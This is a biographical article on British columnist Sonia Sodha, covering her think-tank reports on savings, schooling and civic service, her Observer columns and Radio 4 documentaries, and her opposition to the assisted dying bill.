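# Sonia Sodha: career in policy research, Labour politics and journalism

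## Policy work at IPPR, Demos and in Ed Miliband's office

Sonia Sodha is a British columnist and broadcaster who was chief leader writer of The Observer, a Sunday newspaper. She has written both leaders, which are unsigned editorials giving the newspaper's view, and columns, which carry her name and give her own. She came to journalism after about ten years in policy and politics. She spent much of that time at think tanks, which research public policy and publish proposals for governments and parties. Think tanks cannot enact their proposals, so Sodha's depended on ministers, who dropped some of them.

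Sodha has a BA in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) and an MPhil, a two-year master's degree, in politics, both from Oxford. She worked at the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, and in the Race Equality Unit of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before joining the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, according to the author's note in Sodha and Lister's *The Saving Gateway* (2006). The note in Sodha and Margo's *Thursday's Child* (2008) also mentions a spell with a congressman, without a name or date.

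### Savings and schools at IPPR

Her early research at IPPR dealt with asset-based welfare, the idea that the state should help people build savings as well as top up their incomes. The Labour government's Child Trust Fund gave every child born since 2002 a modest sum to draw on at 18. Its Saving Gateway, still a pilot in 2006, added public money to what people on low incomes saved. In a paper, Sodha and Ruth Lister, a professor of social policy at Loughborough University, set out how the pilot could become a national scheme. Lister wrote the chapter on poverty and saving, and Sodha wrote the introduction and the chapter on design.

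Sodha objected that tax relief on Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs) and Personal Equity Plans, which cost the government £1.75 billion a year, rewarded people on higher incomes, who least needed a reason to save. She wanted to pay low earners a direct bonus, perhaps 50p for every pound saved over two years, with the rate doubled for the first two months to draw people in. The bonus would be based on the highest balance a saver reached, so a family could empty the account to repair a car and still receive it. She kept the rate low because a generous match would pay people for saving they would have done anyway and make it more profitable to borrow money to deposit. About 5.5 million people would qualify under the simplest eligibility test, and she estimated that the scheme would cost around £180 million in its first year if 30 per cent of them took part.

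The evidence that owning savings had wider benefits was weaker than the costings. A study that Sodha cited found that people who held £300 to £600 at 23 were more likely to have a job at 33, and had better mental health, after allowing for other differences. She conceded that the kind of person who has savings might simply be the kind who does well later. Lister cautioned that governments should not expect people who struggle to get through the week to cut their living standards further in order to save.

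Ministers took an interest all the same. The Treasury hosted IPPR's seminar on the scheme in July 2006, and that November *Treasury willing to match savings of the poorest* (Public Finance, 2006) reported widespread support there for a national version. The 2010 Budget, after Labour had lost power, dropped the Saving Gateway as “unaffordable” before it opened nationally. IPPR's Dalia Ben-Galim protested in *Abolition of Saving Gateway will hit poorest families the hardest* (2010), pointing to the rigorous pilots behind it. Six years later a Conservative government announced Help to Save. In IPPR's *Budget 2016* (2016), Clare McNeil, an associate director, took this as an admission that scrapping the earlier scheme had been a mistake. Help to Save pays 50p per pound on a saver's highest balance over two years, which is very close to Sodha's design, though Labour's pilots could have suggested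 much of it independently.

By 2008 Sodha was writing about schools. The title page of her report that year names her and Julia Margo, who ran her research team at IPPR, though some online lists credit Lister as Sodha's co-author. Sodha and Margo began with England's stalled school results. Test scores at seven and eleven had jumped in the late 1990s but levelled off after 2000, and family background still affected children's results more than in many other countries.

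Their first remedy was better teaching. They noted that England recruited its trainee teachers from the top 30 per cent of graduates and Finland from the top 10 per cent. They wanted initial training to last two years instead of one, and 20 compulsory days of further training a year instead of five. These ideas came from a parallel IPPR project, *Those Who Can?*, which Margo and Sodha had written with two colleagues. Margo and Sodha's argument about the purpose of schools was more particular to *Thursday's Child*. They thought the system rewarded a narrow band of attainment and neglected teamwork, self-management and the wish to learn, which they believed also decide how young people fare. Sodha told Public Finance, in *Radical reforms proposed to infant teaching*, “Improving results can't just be about focusing on maths, English and science.”

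In practice this meant structured play at the centre of the curriculum for five- to seven-year-olds, a trained counsellor in every school, and one teacher responsible for following each child's overall progress up to age 14. They asked only for pilots of two further ideas: infant classes of 13 to 17 in some deprived areas, and groups of 100 to 120 pupils within secondary schools, each taught by a team of four or five teachers. National tests would stay and also cover the wider skills. They left the education department and its agencies to investigate how to test those skills, which was a large gap because, by their own account, schools teach what the tests measure.

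They also wanted to divide the school year into five eight-week terms, with two-week breaks between them and four weeks off in summer. Pupils would still have had twelve weeks of holiday, but more evenly spread. The aim was to limit what children forget over a long summer, a loss that falls hardest on poorer pupils. Writing for the think tank Civitas, Quentin (2008) agreed in *More ambition required for next Thursday’s Child* that the problem was real, and called IPPR the think tank New Labour relied on most.

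### Service Nation and its critics

Sodha then moved to Demos, another British think tank. *Stitch in time*, a 2009 interim report she wrote with Guglielmi on pupils who disengage from school, describes her as a senior researcher on Demos's Capabilities Programme, which she later ran. In December 2009 Demos published *Service Nation*, which she wrote with Dan Leighton. It was about civic service, which is organised, usually unpaid work for the community done as part of a public scheme.

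Politicians were already interested in the idea. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, wanted every young person to do 50 hours of community service by 19, and David Cameron, then Leader of the Opposition, had backed a summer scheme for 16-year-olds. The report's team, writing for Progressive Britain, a group close to Labour, welcomed both plans but thought them too narrow. They argued from the principle behind military national service, which Britain abolished in 1960, that members of the same society owe something to each other. They also cited practical benefits. Young people in American and Canadian schemes had become more motivated and better at teamwork and communication. Results had improved in inner-city schools where City Year, an American charity, placed 18- to 24-year-olds as mentors and tutors. Pupils who took part in social projects did better at school and took fewer risks. Much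 of this evidence was correlational, and schools or teenagers that sign up may differ from the rest to begin with.

James Crabtree, managing editor of the magazine Prospect, reviewed the report in his article *Demos vs the Conservatives* (2009) and disclosed that he had worked with both authors. By his account, they dismissed as over-hyped the hope that civic service would cure social fragmentation. They judged schemes on four narrower aims: personal development, active citizenship, benefit to the community and engaging the young.

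Before settling on proposals, Demos held a deliberative event, a format Sodha later made a radio documentary about, with 54 young people. The participants stressed that one scheme for one age group would not suit everyone, so the report's proposals covered people from school age to retirement. The table draws on Progressive Britain, Children & Young People Now's *Compulsory community service could generate 1bn* and the Adam Smith Institute's *Slave nation*.

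| Stage | Proposal | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| School | Community projects as part of the national curriculum | Yes |
| 16 to 18, in full-time education | Vocational qualifications in service | No |
| 18 to 24 | Full-time placements, like a gap year, with means-tested grants and subsidised loans | No |
| University | 100 hours over a three-year degree | Yes |
| After graduation | More places on schemes such as Teach First, which puts graduates into schools as teachers | No |
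| Working life | Chances to serve through an employer; a week's service leave a year for public employees | No |

The report's proposals ran “from the age of seven to adulthood” and asked for “compulsory service learning” in the curriculum, according to quotations in The Marmalade Sandwich's *Children, the state, and social engineering* (2009), a hostile blog post. Children & Young People Now also gave seven as the starting age for the school duty, though the team's own article referred to the curriculum for 11- to 16-year-olds. The article said more softly that university students should be “expected” to serve, but Sodha did not dispute the obligation. She told the Sunday Herald, in *Forget booze books students now face forced national service*, that 100 hours came to about an hour a week, and that undergraduates had done well enough out of the system for this to be a fair request.

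The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the whole scheme coercive. It quoted the report's definition of civic service, which unlike volunteering is an “integral or implied expectation in return for the benefits that citizenship confers”, and concluded that this meant volunteering by force. That is correct for pupils and undergraduates, and the institute made a good practical point that compulsory hours would hurt students who already work to pay their way. It is wrong about the rest of the scheme, because nobody would have had to take a service qualification or a gap-year placement, and the week's leave for public employees was an entitlement. The institute objected to that leave over who would pay for it, which has little to do with coercion.

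Crabtree made the opposite objection, that *Service Nation* was too timid about compulsion. He and the Labour MP Frank Field had proposed earlier that year, in a cover essay that Prospect (2009) promoted heavily, that all young people should have to serve at some point between 16 and 25. In IPPR's *Youth Tracker* (2010) he called for at least six months' service, on a modest wage, in mixed groups, so that the poorest children in Tottenham would work beside the children of royalty. He wanted service to be compulsory because a voluntary scheme would draw only those who chose to join, which would limit the mixing. He thought *Service Nation*'s own evidence supported him. Participants at the Demos event disliked compulsion in general, especially for young people who had caring duties or whose families needed their wages. Yet when organisers asked whether pupils should have to do some volunteering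 while at school, 74 per cent said yes at the start and 84 per cent at the end.

The two findings are compatible, as Crabtree partly acknowledged, because a person can accept a rule for schools and reject it for adults. If all 54 voted, the shift was about five people. The vote supports the school proposal but is not evidence for or against six months of service at 18. It does not support the 100 hours at university either. Crabtree did not mention those hours and described the report as going no further than schools.

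Crabtree's criticism about who would take part was stronger. The team had presented civic service as a chance for the one in five people aged 16 to 25 who were not in work, education or training. But among people who had left school, it would be compulsory only for undergraduates. The young people with most to gain could stay away, and a student might complete all 100 hours without meeting any of them. Crabtree still judged the Demos model the most realistic to build in the medium term, and wrote that the evidence seemed to support it.

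The scheme's funding caused a separate row. It would cost £450 million a year, which the report proposed to raise by charging interest on student loans at 2.5 per cent above inflation. The reasoning, published by Progressive Britain, was that taxpayers already subsidised each student's course by £15,000, that graduates earned on average £600,000 more over a lifetime than other people, and that the charge would bring in £1.2 billion a year, some of it for grants to young people doing service. The team answered the worry that dearer loans would put people off university by pointing out that the United States and New Zealand charged students more and had higher participation. That is a weak reply, because countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of cost. The charge would also have raised well over twice what the scheme needed, so the report was in effect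 proposing a reform of student finance as well.

David Lammy, the higher education minister, told the Sunday Herald that he hoped to see national civic service in Labour's manifesto but would not make students pay for it. Liam Burn, president of the National Union of Students in Scotland, liked the idea of students in the community but rejected both the compulsion and the interest. In *David Lammy's national service plans are an insult to every student*, the University and College Union accused the minister of backing a scheme built on student debt while a review of university funding was still to come. After the 2010 election, the new government went ahead with Cameron's version, a voluntary programme for teenagers called National Citizen Service.

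Sodha's next Demos report, *Ex curricula* (Sodha and Margo, 2010), returned to schools, looking at pupils who disengage early and end up out of education and work. Sodha and Margo's most striking proposal was to end head teachers' power to exclude pupils permanently. According to a news report, *Scrap school exclusions, thinktank demands*, they argued that exclusion let heads “wash their hands” of a child. A school could still pay for a place elsewhere, either early on or in response to bad behaviour, but the pupil would stay on its roll and the head would remain accountable until the child joined another school. This would give heads a reason to care whether the place they bought was any good. As with the Saving Gateway, Sodha looked for where a rule rewarded the wrong thing and tried to change the incentive.

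### Miliband, Which? and the charities

Ed Miliband became Labour leader in September 2010, which made him Leader of the Opposition, the head of the largest party outside government in the British parliament. Sodha joined his office as a senior policy adviser. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ms Sonia Sodha* and the RSA's *Sonia Sodha*, both short biographies, mention the post but don't include dates or the policies she handled. Politicians present their advisers' work under their own names, so her contribution to Labour's policies at the time is hard to identify.

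In these years she was also head of public services and consumer rights at Which?, the consumers' association, and head of policy and strategy at the Dartington Social Research Unit, a charity that studies services for children. The order of these jobs is uncertain. The Ditchley Foundation lists them apparently most recent first, with Dartington between Miliband's office and Which?. The RSA says she went to Which? from Miliband's office and mentions Dartington without saying when she was there, while other accounts put Dartington before Miliband's office. She was at Demos when *Service Nation* came out in December 2009. She cannot have advised Miliband as Leader of the Opposition before September 2010, and she was at Which? by January 2014, so her time with him falls somewhere between those two dates.

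The January 2014 date comes from a report in The Times that Sodha had influenced Labour's plan for the banks. Miliband had announced the day before that a Labour government would make the largest high-street banks sell enough branches to create at least two new competitors, and would cap any one bank's market share. A handful of banks held most current accounts and most lending to small firms, and Labour argued that customers got a poor deal as a result. Sodha was by then at Which?, so the report is evidence of her standing with Miliband's circle after she had left it, but does not show what she did while she worked there.

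The plan never took effect because Labour lost the general election of May 2015. The Competition and Markets Authority, the regulator that Miliband had wanted to oversee the sales, held its own inquiry into retail banking and decided in 2016 not to break up the banks. It instead ordered the largest banks to let customers share their account data with rival firms, hoping that easier comparison would increase competition.

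Sodha kept up her interest in civic service through charities. The RSA lists her as a trustee of City Year, whose American results *Service Nation* had cited, and as a governor of a primary school in Wandsworth, south London. The Private Equity Foundation, which supported the Demos report, was bringing City Year to Britain at the time, as Crabtree pointed out in Prospect. According to the Ditchley Foundation, Sodha was also a trustee of two grant-making charities, Trust for London and the Indigo Trust.

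Her role at Generation Change, a partnership of organisations that run volunteering and community projects for young people, is less clear. The partnership supported a Demos sequel, *Service Nation 2020*, in which Birdwell, Scott and Reynolds (2015) thanked Sodha and a colleague by name straight after thanking the partnership. This suggests that she worked there, but does not show in what post. *Service Nation 2020* drew on better evidence than she and Leighton had in 2009, including randomised trials with three providers, in which young people who took part showed more empathy, cooperation and sense of community. Unlike the 2009 report, it recommended that participation be voluntary, with a right for pupils to take part through their schools “if they want to” and an optional award for those who completed 50 hours.

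## The Observer and The Guardian, to 2025

Sodha moved into journalism in about 2014. In an October 2019 interview with the speakers' agency Speakers Corner, *How Has Journalism Changed Since The Brexit Vote?*, she said she had worked in journalism for about five years and called the move “sideways”. She was still at Which? in January 2014, so she probably started later that year. An undated RSA biography also lists her as a freelance policy and strategy consultant while she was at The Observer.

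By 2019 Sodha was chief leader writer and a columnist at The Observer, a Sunday paper, and deputy opinion editor at The Guardian, which came out Monday to Saturday. An opinion editor mostly commissions and edits other people's articles. Guardian Media Group published both papers and put them on one website, so people often cite her Observer columns as Guardian ones.

As chief leader writer she wrote a leader every weekend. That means choosing a subject from the week's news, working out what the paper should say about it and making the case in a few hundred words. The editor decides the line a leader takes, and the writer may not agree with it, so Sodha's signed columns are the reliable guide to her own opinions. She told Speakers Corner that she wrote the editorial column, but this does not identify her as the author of any particular leader.

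The interview took place when Parliament was deadlocked over Brexit. Sodha said every big vote felt important, but the story had become “a bit boring”. Much of the news was about parliamentary procedure, which she thought most voters did not care about, and the main arguments had not changed in three years. She was more concerned about how to cover populist politicians such as Donald Trump and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, but did not offer a solution. She accused Johnson of setting traps for journalists and opposition politicians, and said government sources were giving reporters false information.

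### Signed columns

Sodha wrote about politics, economics and social affairs, according to a short biography published by the Fairness Foundation. Her column of 17 April 2016, less than three weeks before London elected a new mayor, was headlined *Zac Goldsmith is playing with fire as he bids to lure Asian voters*. Goldsmith was the Conservative candidate, and his campaign had sent leaflets to Londoners of Indian and other South Asian backgrounds warning that Labour, the party of his opponent Sadiq Khan, wanted to tax family jewellery. A mayor of London has no power to levy such a tax. Goldsmith denied running a divisive campaign and said he was asking fair questions about Khan's judgement. Khan won by 57 per cent to 43.

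In a signed feature in February 2017, Sodha asked whether a basic income could be an answer to automation, fewer jobs and lower wages. A basic income is a regular payment from the state that people keep whether or not they work. Finland had just begun to pay 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years. The later results were only modestly encouraging. Recipients reported better wellbeing and worked about six days more in a year than a comparison group. Because everyone in the trial was unemployed at the start, it could not show how people in work would respond, which matters more for a payment meant to protect people from automation.

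In *Don't blame parents for wanting the best for their kids*, published on 30 June 2019, Sodha wanted to change the private school system rather than criticise the families who used it. Her argument at Demos about exclusions had similarly focused on changing head teachers' incentives. A parent who gives up a private school place does almost nothing to reduce inequality between schools and disadvantages their own child. But parents who pay fees also have a reason to oppose reform and are often well placed to do so. In September 2019, Labour's conference voted to bring private schools into the state sector. The party did not do this when it returned to government, but it added VAT to private school fees from January 2025.

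In April 2020, Sodha criticised a fashionable idea in policy research in *Nudge theory is a poor substitute for hard science in matters of life or death*. Nudge theory holds that governments can change behaviour by altering how they present a choice, without banning or taxing anything. She objected that politicians were using behavioural economics to justify flawed decisions about the coronavirus. Britain had locked down in late March, after official advisers suggested that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. More than 600 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. The letter supports her complaint about this use of the theory, but it is not a reason to discard nudges that have worked elsewhere, such as automatic pension enrolment with a right to opt out, which greatly increased the number of workers who save.

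Her column of 26 May 2024 made her some enemies on the left. Rishi Sunak had called a general election four days earlier, and Sodha argued that left-wing voters who disliked the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, would be foolish and self-indulgent to split the Labour vote. One reason she gave was that three female Labour MPs might lose their seats. In each British constituency, the candidate with the most votes becomes the MP, so two parties that compete for similar voters can let a third one win.

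Richard Murphy, an accountant and tax campaigner, replied the next day on his blog, Tax Research UK (2024). He noted that Sodha herself acknowledged that many on the left saw almost no difference between Starmer's party and the Conservatives. He saw no reason for these people to be loyal to Labour or give up the chance to elect someone who shared their views. He also rejected the appeal on behalf of the three MPs, because he expected them to vote for harmful laws regardless of their sex. He doubted that Sodha had voted for Margaret Thatcher or Theresa May because they were women.

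Murphy's first point is his best. A warning about split votes only works on people who would rather have Labour than the Conservatives, and the less difference they see between the two, the less they lose by voting for someone else. Sodha needed to persuade them that the difference was large. Murphy also said that she wanted to deny the left a political choice, but that does not follow. She was telling people how to use their votes, as columnists do before every election. He was also “quite sure” that she was close to the Labour hierarchy, but gave no evidence.

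Despite the split, Labour took office in July with 411 seats on about 34 per cent of the vote. The party did lose some MPs because of the split. Thangam Debbonaire, a member of Starmer's shadow cabinet, lost Bristol Central to the Greens, and independents who opposed Labour's position on Gaza took several other seats.

### Sex and gender

Sodha's columns on sex and gender caused the most dispute. She held the view usually called gender-critical, that sex is biological and distinct from gender identity, a person's own sense of being a man or a woman. She argued that the law should allow some women's services and spaces to be organised by sex, and that people should be able to say so without losing their jobs.

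Scotland became a test of this position in December 2022, when its parliament passed a bill to make it easier to change one's legal sex. The bill would have removed the requirement for a medical diagnosis and lowered the minimum age from 18 to 16. The British government blocked it the next month, and Sodha discussed the decision on The Spectator's podcast with Iain Macwhirter, who had written the magazine's cover article about it. Opponents of the bill feared that it would weaken women's services, because more people could change their legal sex, with fewer checks. The Scottish government answered that the bill would not change equality law, and that trans people should not need a psychiatric diagnosis for the state to recognise who they were.

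Refuges for women who have escaped violent men show the wider disagreement most clearly. Gender-critical feminists say that some of these women need a place without males, which a refuge cannot promise if it admits people by gender identity. Their critics reply that trans women are also victims of violence and need somewhere to go, that a general rule excluding them treats each of them as a danger because of what other people have done, and that enforcing it would mean questioning women who look masculine. Gender-critical feminists usually answer that women's refuges already turn away harmless men without accusing them of anything, and that trans women should have their own services. This answer is weaker in the many places where those services do not exist. There is also little good British data on whether trans women pose more risk than other women, so each side tends to use the comparison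 that suits it.

On 16 April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that “sex” and “woman” in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex, the reading gender-critical campaigners had wanted. The judges also said that the Act still protects trans people from discrimination. They were interpreting what Parliament had written, so the ruling does not settle whether the law should define sex this way. Sodha has continued to take part in the argument. That October the Battle of Ideas, a festival of debates, listed her for a session called “After the Supreme Court: the end of trans ideology?”

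### Awards

The Society of Editors, which represents senior journalists, shortlisted Sodha for Commentator of the Year in 2023, as one of six candidates alongside Marina Hyde and Nesrine Malik of The Guardian (Society of Editors, *Congratulations to those shortlisted for the Media Freedom Awards 2023*, 2023). The following year, the society split the award in two and shortlisted her as one of seven candidates in the broadsheet category (Meadows, *Shortlist announced for Media Freedom Awards*, 2024). She was not among the six candidates in that category in 2025 (Society of Editors, *Congratulations to those shortlisted for the Media Freedom Awards 2025*, 2025).

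### The sale of The Observer

By the time of the 2025 awards she had left The Observer, which had changed owners that spring. Guardian Media Group agreed in December 2024 to transfer the paper to Tortoise Media, a news company whose editor, James Harding, would also edit The Observer. Journalists at The Guardian and The Observer had gone on strike that month to oppose the transfer. Tortoise raised £20 million for the deal, and the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian, put in another £5 million and took 9 per cent of the combined business.

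Staff who did not want to move to Tortoise could take voluntary redundancy. In *Around one third of Observer staff ‘taking redundancy’ ahead of Tortoise transfer*, a report for the trade publication Press Gazette, Ponsford (2025) wrote that the first deadline was 5 February 2025 and that payments were capped at £120,000 plus notice. More than 20 of about 70 employees had accepted by then. The offer seems to have reopened later. Ponsford and Maher reported in *Rachel Sylvester named Observer political editor as around half staff leave title* that by April about half the staff had taken it and around six more had found jobs at The Guardian. These figures came from unnamed sources, and neither company would confirm them.

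The offer did not extend to freelances, some of whom had written for the paper for decades. Tortoise was to give them contracts until March 2026, but it dropped Carole Cadwalladr, an investigative journalist who had freelanced for the paper for 20 years, after she publicly criticised the sale. The National Union of Journalists expressed “serious concern” about this, according to *Carole Cadwalladr dropped by Tortoise ahead of Observer takeover* (Ponsford, 2025).

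Guardian Media Group published its last edition of The Observer on Easter Sunday, 20 April 2025, and Tortoise published its first a week later. Press Gazette's reports on the redundancies do not mention Sodha, so they do not show whether she accepted the offer. The Indigo Trust, where she is a trustee, describes her as a former chief leader writer of The Observer and a former columnist for The Observer and The Guardian. By October she was writing for The Times and the magazine The New World.

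## Radio documentaries, television and freelance writing

While at The Observer, Sodha was also one of many presenters of *Analysis*, a half-hour BBC Radio 4 documentary programme about the ideas behind public policy. She presented at least nine editions between 2016 and 2022. Several covered subjects she had worked on at think tanks, this time featuring people who disagreed with one another.

### Radio 4 documentaries

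In February 2016 Sodha compared two councils in BBC Radio 4's *Multiculturalism: Newham v Leicester*. White British people were a minority in both places, making up about 45 per cent of Leicester's population and 17 per cent of Newham's in the 2011 census. Since the 1970s, Labour councils had helped immigrants settle by working with ethnic minority and faith groups, and she used Leicester as an example of this approach. Newham, in east London, had moved away from it. Its council stopped paying for events aimed at a single community, removed foreign-language newspapers from its libraries and put money into English lessons.

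Community groups can reach newcomers whom a council cannot, but their leaders may not speak for the women or young people in them, and grants give people a reason to organise separately. Newham's policy encouraged people to mix but disadvantaged older residents who were unlikely to learn English. Comparing the two places cannot show which approach is better, because Newham's population also turns over much faster than Leicester's. In 2022 groups of young Hindu and Muslim men clashed in Leicester over several weeks. The clashes hurt the city's reputation for harmony but do not show that the council's model was to blame.

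That July she presented *Money for Nothing*, about basic income, which was also the subject of her newspaper feature the following February. The guests who supported the idea had very different reasons. Caroline Lucas, a Green MP, saw it as a way to depend less on economic growth. Anthony Painter of the RSA wanted protection against insecure work, and Sam Bowman of the Adam Smith Institute, which had attacked *Service Nation* as coercive, made a free-market case. Ed Miliband, her former boss, worried that the welfare state had not kept up with changes in work. Jon Cruddas, a Labour MP, objected that the left existed to improve the workplace and would be giving up on it. Supporters with such different aims would probably disagree about the size of the payment and which benefits it should replace.

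In March 2018 she asked what universities are for. Tony Blair had set a target for half of young people to enter higher education, and England had almost reached it. The American economist Bryan Caplan argued against such expansion. He thinks employers use degrees largely to sort applicants, so each extra graduate makes a degree more necessary for everyone else without making anyone better at the job. Alison Wolf, who studies vocational education, complained that almost every other country had a more varied system than England's. By contrast, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum said societies urgently needed the critical thinking and respectful debate that a good undergraduate education provides.

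In *Harsh but fair analysis*, a review for the higher education website Wonkhe, Dickinson agreed with Nussbaum about the need but doubted that degrees met it. He was more impressed by Coventry University's partnership with the manufacturer Unipart, Sodha's example of the value of vocational degrees. The partnership also poses a difficulty for Caplan's argument, because engineering students who train with a manufacturer learn things that employers use. Graduates' higher pay does not settle whether degrees teach skills or only sort people, since either would produce it.

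Sodha herself was sceptical. She said people learn to think of the most selective universities as “Aston Martins”, but these universities start with the strongest students, so their results may owe less to teaching than they seem to. She had conceded a similar point about people with savings at IPPR. She added that whoever pays for university, the time and money “could be spent doing something else”. Dickinson called this point important, and wanted universities to justify themselves by something better than graduate salaries or the Victorian ideal of learning for its own sake. It is a fair test, but it depends on the alternatives, and in 2018 an 18-year-old who turned down a university place had few good apprenticeships to choose from, as Wolf complained.

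*Deliberative Democracy* followed in March 2019. In deliberative democracy, a group of citizens hears evidence and discusses it before deciding. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members partly by lot so that they resemble the wider population, and experts and campaigners from each side put their case to them. Demos had used a small version with young people for *Service Nation*. According to the BBC's episode notes for *Analysis*, reproduced in the Play Podcasts directory, Sodha asked whether assemblies could heal political divisions and find a better way forward on Brexit. Supporters believe assemblies avoid rushed laws, populism and winner-takes-all results.

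The main example was Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion. In 2017, 64 per cent of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason, which was further than most politicians had been willing to go. A parliamentary committee then worked on the proposals, and in May 2018 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Many people in Ireland credit the assembly with helping the country change the law without an upheaval. The similar figures suggest that the assembly was a good guide to public opinion, but not that it changed people's minds, and Irish views on abortion had been softening for years.

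A citizens' assembly on Brexit would have been harder than Ireland's. Ireland held its assembly before its referendum, to work out what to ask, whereas Britain would have held one nearly three years after voting. Many Leave voters would have seen it as an attempt to undo their vote. Parliament never set one up, and the general election of December 2019 settled the matter.

Her next programme, in July 2019, was *A shorter working week*. Working hours in Britain had fallen through the first half of the twentieth century, and the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week. In the 1970s people across the political spectrum expected the eight-hour day to shrink to six, but hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Sodha asked why, and whether a four-day week was possible without widening inequality. It could widen inequality because an office may get the same work done in four days, while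 a care home needs staff on the fifth and must either hire more people or keep its workers on five days. Two months after the programme, Labour promised an average full-time week of 32 hours within ten years. In a British trial in 2022, 56 of 61 employers continued with shorter hours after six months, though all had volunteered and presumably expected it to suit them.

Sodha's biographies mention a documentary on the future of work without naming it. JLA, a speakers' agency, lists it as part of *Analysis*. *A shorter working week* is the closest match, but *Money for Nothing* and BBC Radio 4's *Who Speaks for the Workers?* would also fit. In the latter, she asked who would get workers a fair deal as union membership fell and the gig economy grew. The description may well cover all three.

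Sodha made two programmes about the pandemic. In July 2020 she returned to nudge theory, the subject of her April column, and asked where the advisers' worry that people would tire of lockdown, known as “behavioural fatigue”, had come from. According to Play Podcasts, the programme's verdict was that the theory was wrong and rested on a misunderstanding of human behaviour. The public had complied far better than most people expected, which is strong evidence against the theory, although the first lockdown had lasted only a few months by then. In March 2021 she examined pandemic science, which had produced vaccines in under a year but also exaggerated, flawed and even falsified evidence.

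That October Sodha asked how “parental alienation”, a disputed psychological theory, had become a common allegation in the family courts. A parent who makes the allegation is accusing the other of turning their child against them. Women's groups said abusive men used it to discredit mothers who reported them, while fathers' groups said some mothers invented abuse to keep children away. Both can happen, and a court has to work out which has happened from a child who may be frightened, loyal to a parent, or both. In 2024 the Family Justice Council, which advises on family law in England and Wales, told courts that parental alienation syndrome has no evidential basis. Its guidance still allows a court to find that a parent has manipulated a child, but only with evidence of what that parent did.

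In BBC Radio 4's *Ending Violence* (2022), Sodha asked whether a world without violence was possible. England and Wales had about 1.2 million violent incidents in the year to March 2020, and most of the perpetrators and most of the victims were men. She focused on gender-based violence and programmes that try to make men less violent, and asked whether those programmes offered lessons for reducing violence in general. The lessons might help where violence comes from a belief that men should settle disputes or control women by force, but they are less likely to help with robberies or fights between drug dealers, where violence serves other purposes.

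### Television and outlets since 2025

Sodha is a political commentator on television. She has been a regular on ITV's *This Morning* since 2022. Prime Performers, an agency that represents her, also lists appearances on the BBC's *Question Time* and *Newsnight* and on Sky News, and the Battle of Ideas also mentions Channel 4.

Since leaving The Observer, she has written for The Times, The New World (formerly The New European), The Independent and The Spectator, and she has a Substack newsletter. In November 2025, just after the BBC's director-general resigned over a misleading edit of a speech by Donald Trump, she discussed the edit on The Spectator's podcast. She has also written about studying law.

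In February 2026, Wikipedia still said that Sodha wrote for The Guardian. This was probably out of date, since the Indigo Trust had already referred to her Guardian and Observer columns in the past tense. Her current outlets are most likely The Times and The New World, which her October 2025 biography for the Battle of Ideas mentions.

### Assisted dying

Sodha's main cause in this period was opposing the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced in October 2024. The bill would have let adults in England and Wales ask for drugs to end their lives if they had the mental capacity to decide and doctors expected them to die within six months. Two doctors would assess each request, and the person would have to take the drugs themselves. Sodha wrote about the issue in *How assisted dying changed my mind on religion* for The Spectator, though the main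 arguments against the bill did not depend on religion. The Battle of Ideas also listed her for a session on whether there is a right to die.

Critics first raised the risk of coercion. A controlling husband or an impatient heir can pressure a sick person for months, and two doctors who hardly know the patient may not notice. Other people need no pressure because they already feel that they are a burden. Leadbeater's supporters answered that the bill made coercion a crime with a sentence of up to 14 years, and that patients could already refuse life-saving treatment, or travel to Switzerland to die, with fewer checks. This is a strong reply about deliberate abuse but a weaker one about people who feel like a burden, since there is no one to prosecute. In Oregon, which has allowed assisted dying since 1997, more than four in ten people who use the law mention this worry, though far more mention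 losing their independence.

Critics also distrusted the safeguards meant to catch such cases. When MPs first approved the bill, it required a High Court judge to agree to each death. Leadbeater later replaced the judge with a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. Opponents complained that MPs had voted for a protection that was then removed. Supporters thought the panel was better placed to spot pressure or a lack of capacity, and they were probably right about its expertise. But the Royal College of Psychiatrists said in May 2025 that it could not support the bill, partly because there were too few psychiatrists.

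The six-month limit raised a different difficulty, because doctors often misjudge how long a patient has left, so some people might die who would have lived for years. The bill's supporters accepted that prognosis was uncertain but pointed out that nobody would have to go ahead, and that in Oregon about a third of those who get the drugs never take them. Opponents also feared that the limit would not last. In 2016 Canada allowed assisted dying only for people whose deaths were reasonably foreseeable, but it dropped that condition five years later, after a court ruled against it. Supporters preferred to cite Oregon, which still requires a terminal illness. Neither Canada nor Oregon is a reliable guide to what British judges and MPs would do.

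The last issue was the state of care for the dying. Hospices in Britain rely heavily on donations, and good palliative care is hard to get in some areas, so a patient might choose death to avoid pain that good care could have relieved. Supporters also wanted better care, but argued that even the best cannot relieve all suffering, and that people dying now should not have to wait for the health service to improve. Both claims are true, and they leave a choice between protecting patients who would suffer without the law and protecting those who might die wrongly because of it. Opponents of the bill gave more weight to the second group. The first group is easier to identify because its members can speak for themselves, while a person pressured into dying leaves little evidence.

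A citizens' jury, the kind of exercise Sodha had examined in 2019, took the opposite view. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine, convened the jury in 2024, and 20 of the 28 jurors wanted to legalise assisted dying in England. They voted on the principle and its broad terms, but much of the argument about Leadbeater's bill was over whether its safeguards would work.

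MPs passed the bill by 330 votes to 275 in November 2024 and by 314 to 291 the following June, so its majority fell from 55 to 23. In the House of Lords, members proposed more than a thousand amendments. Supporters accused opponents of deliberately using up the time available, and opponents replied that the bill was badly drafted and needed the scrutiny. The bill ran out of time in spring 2026 and did not become law. Under the Parliament Acts, the Lords cannot block the same bill a second time if MPs pass it again in the next session. Supporters had raised this option before the bill fell.

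### Juries and pensions

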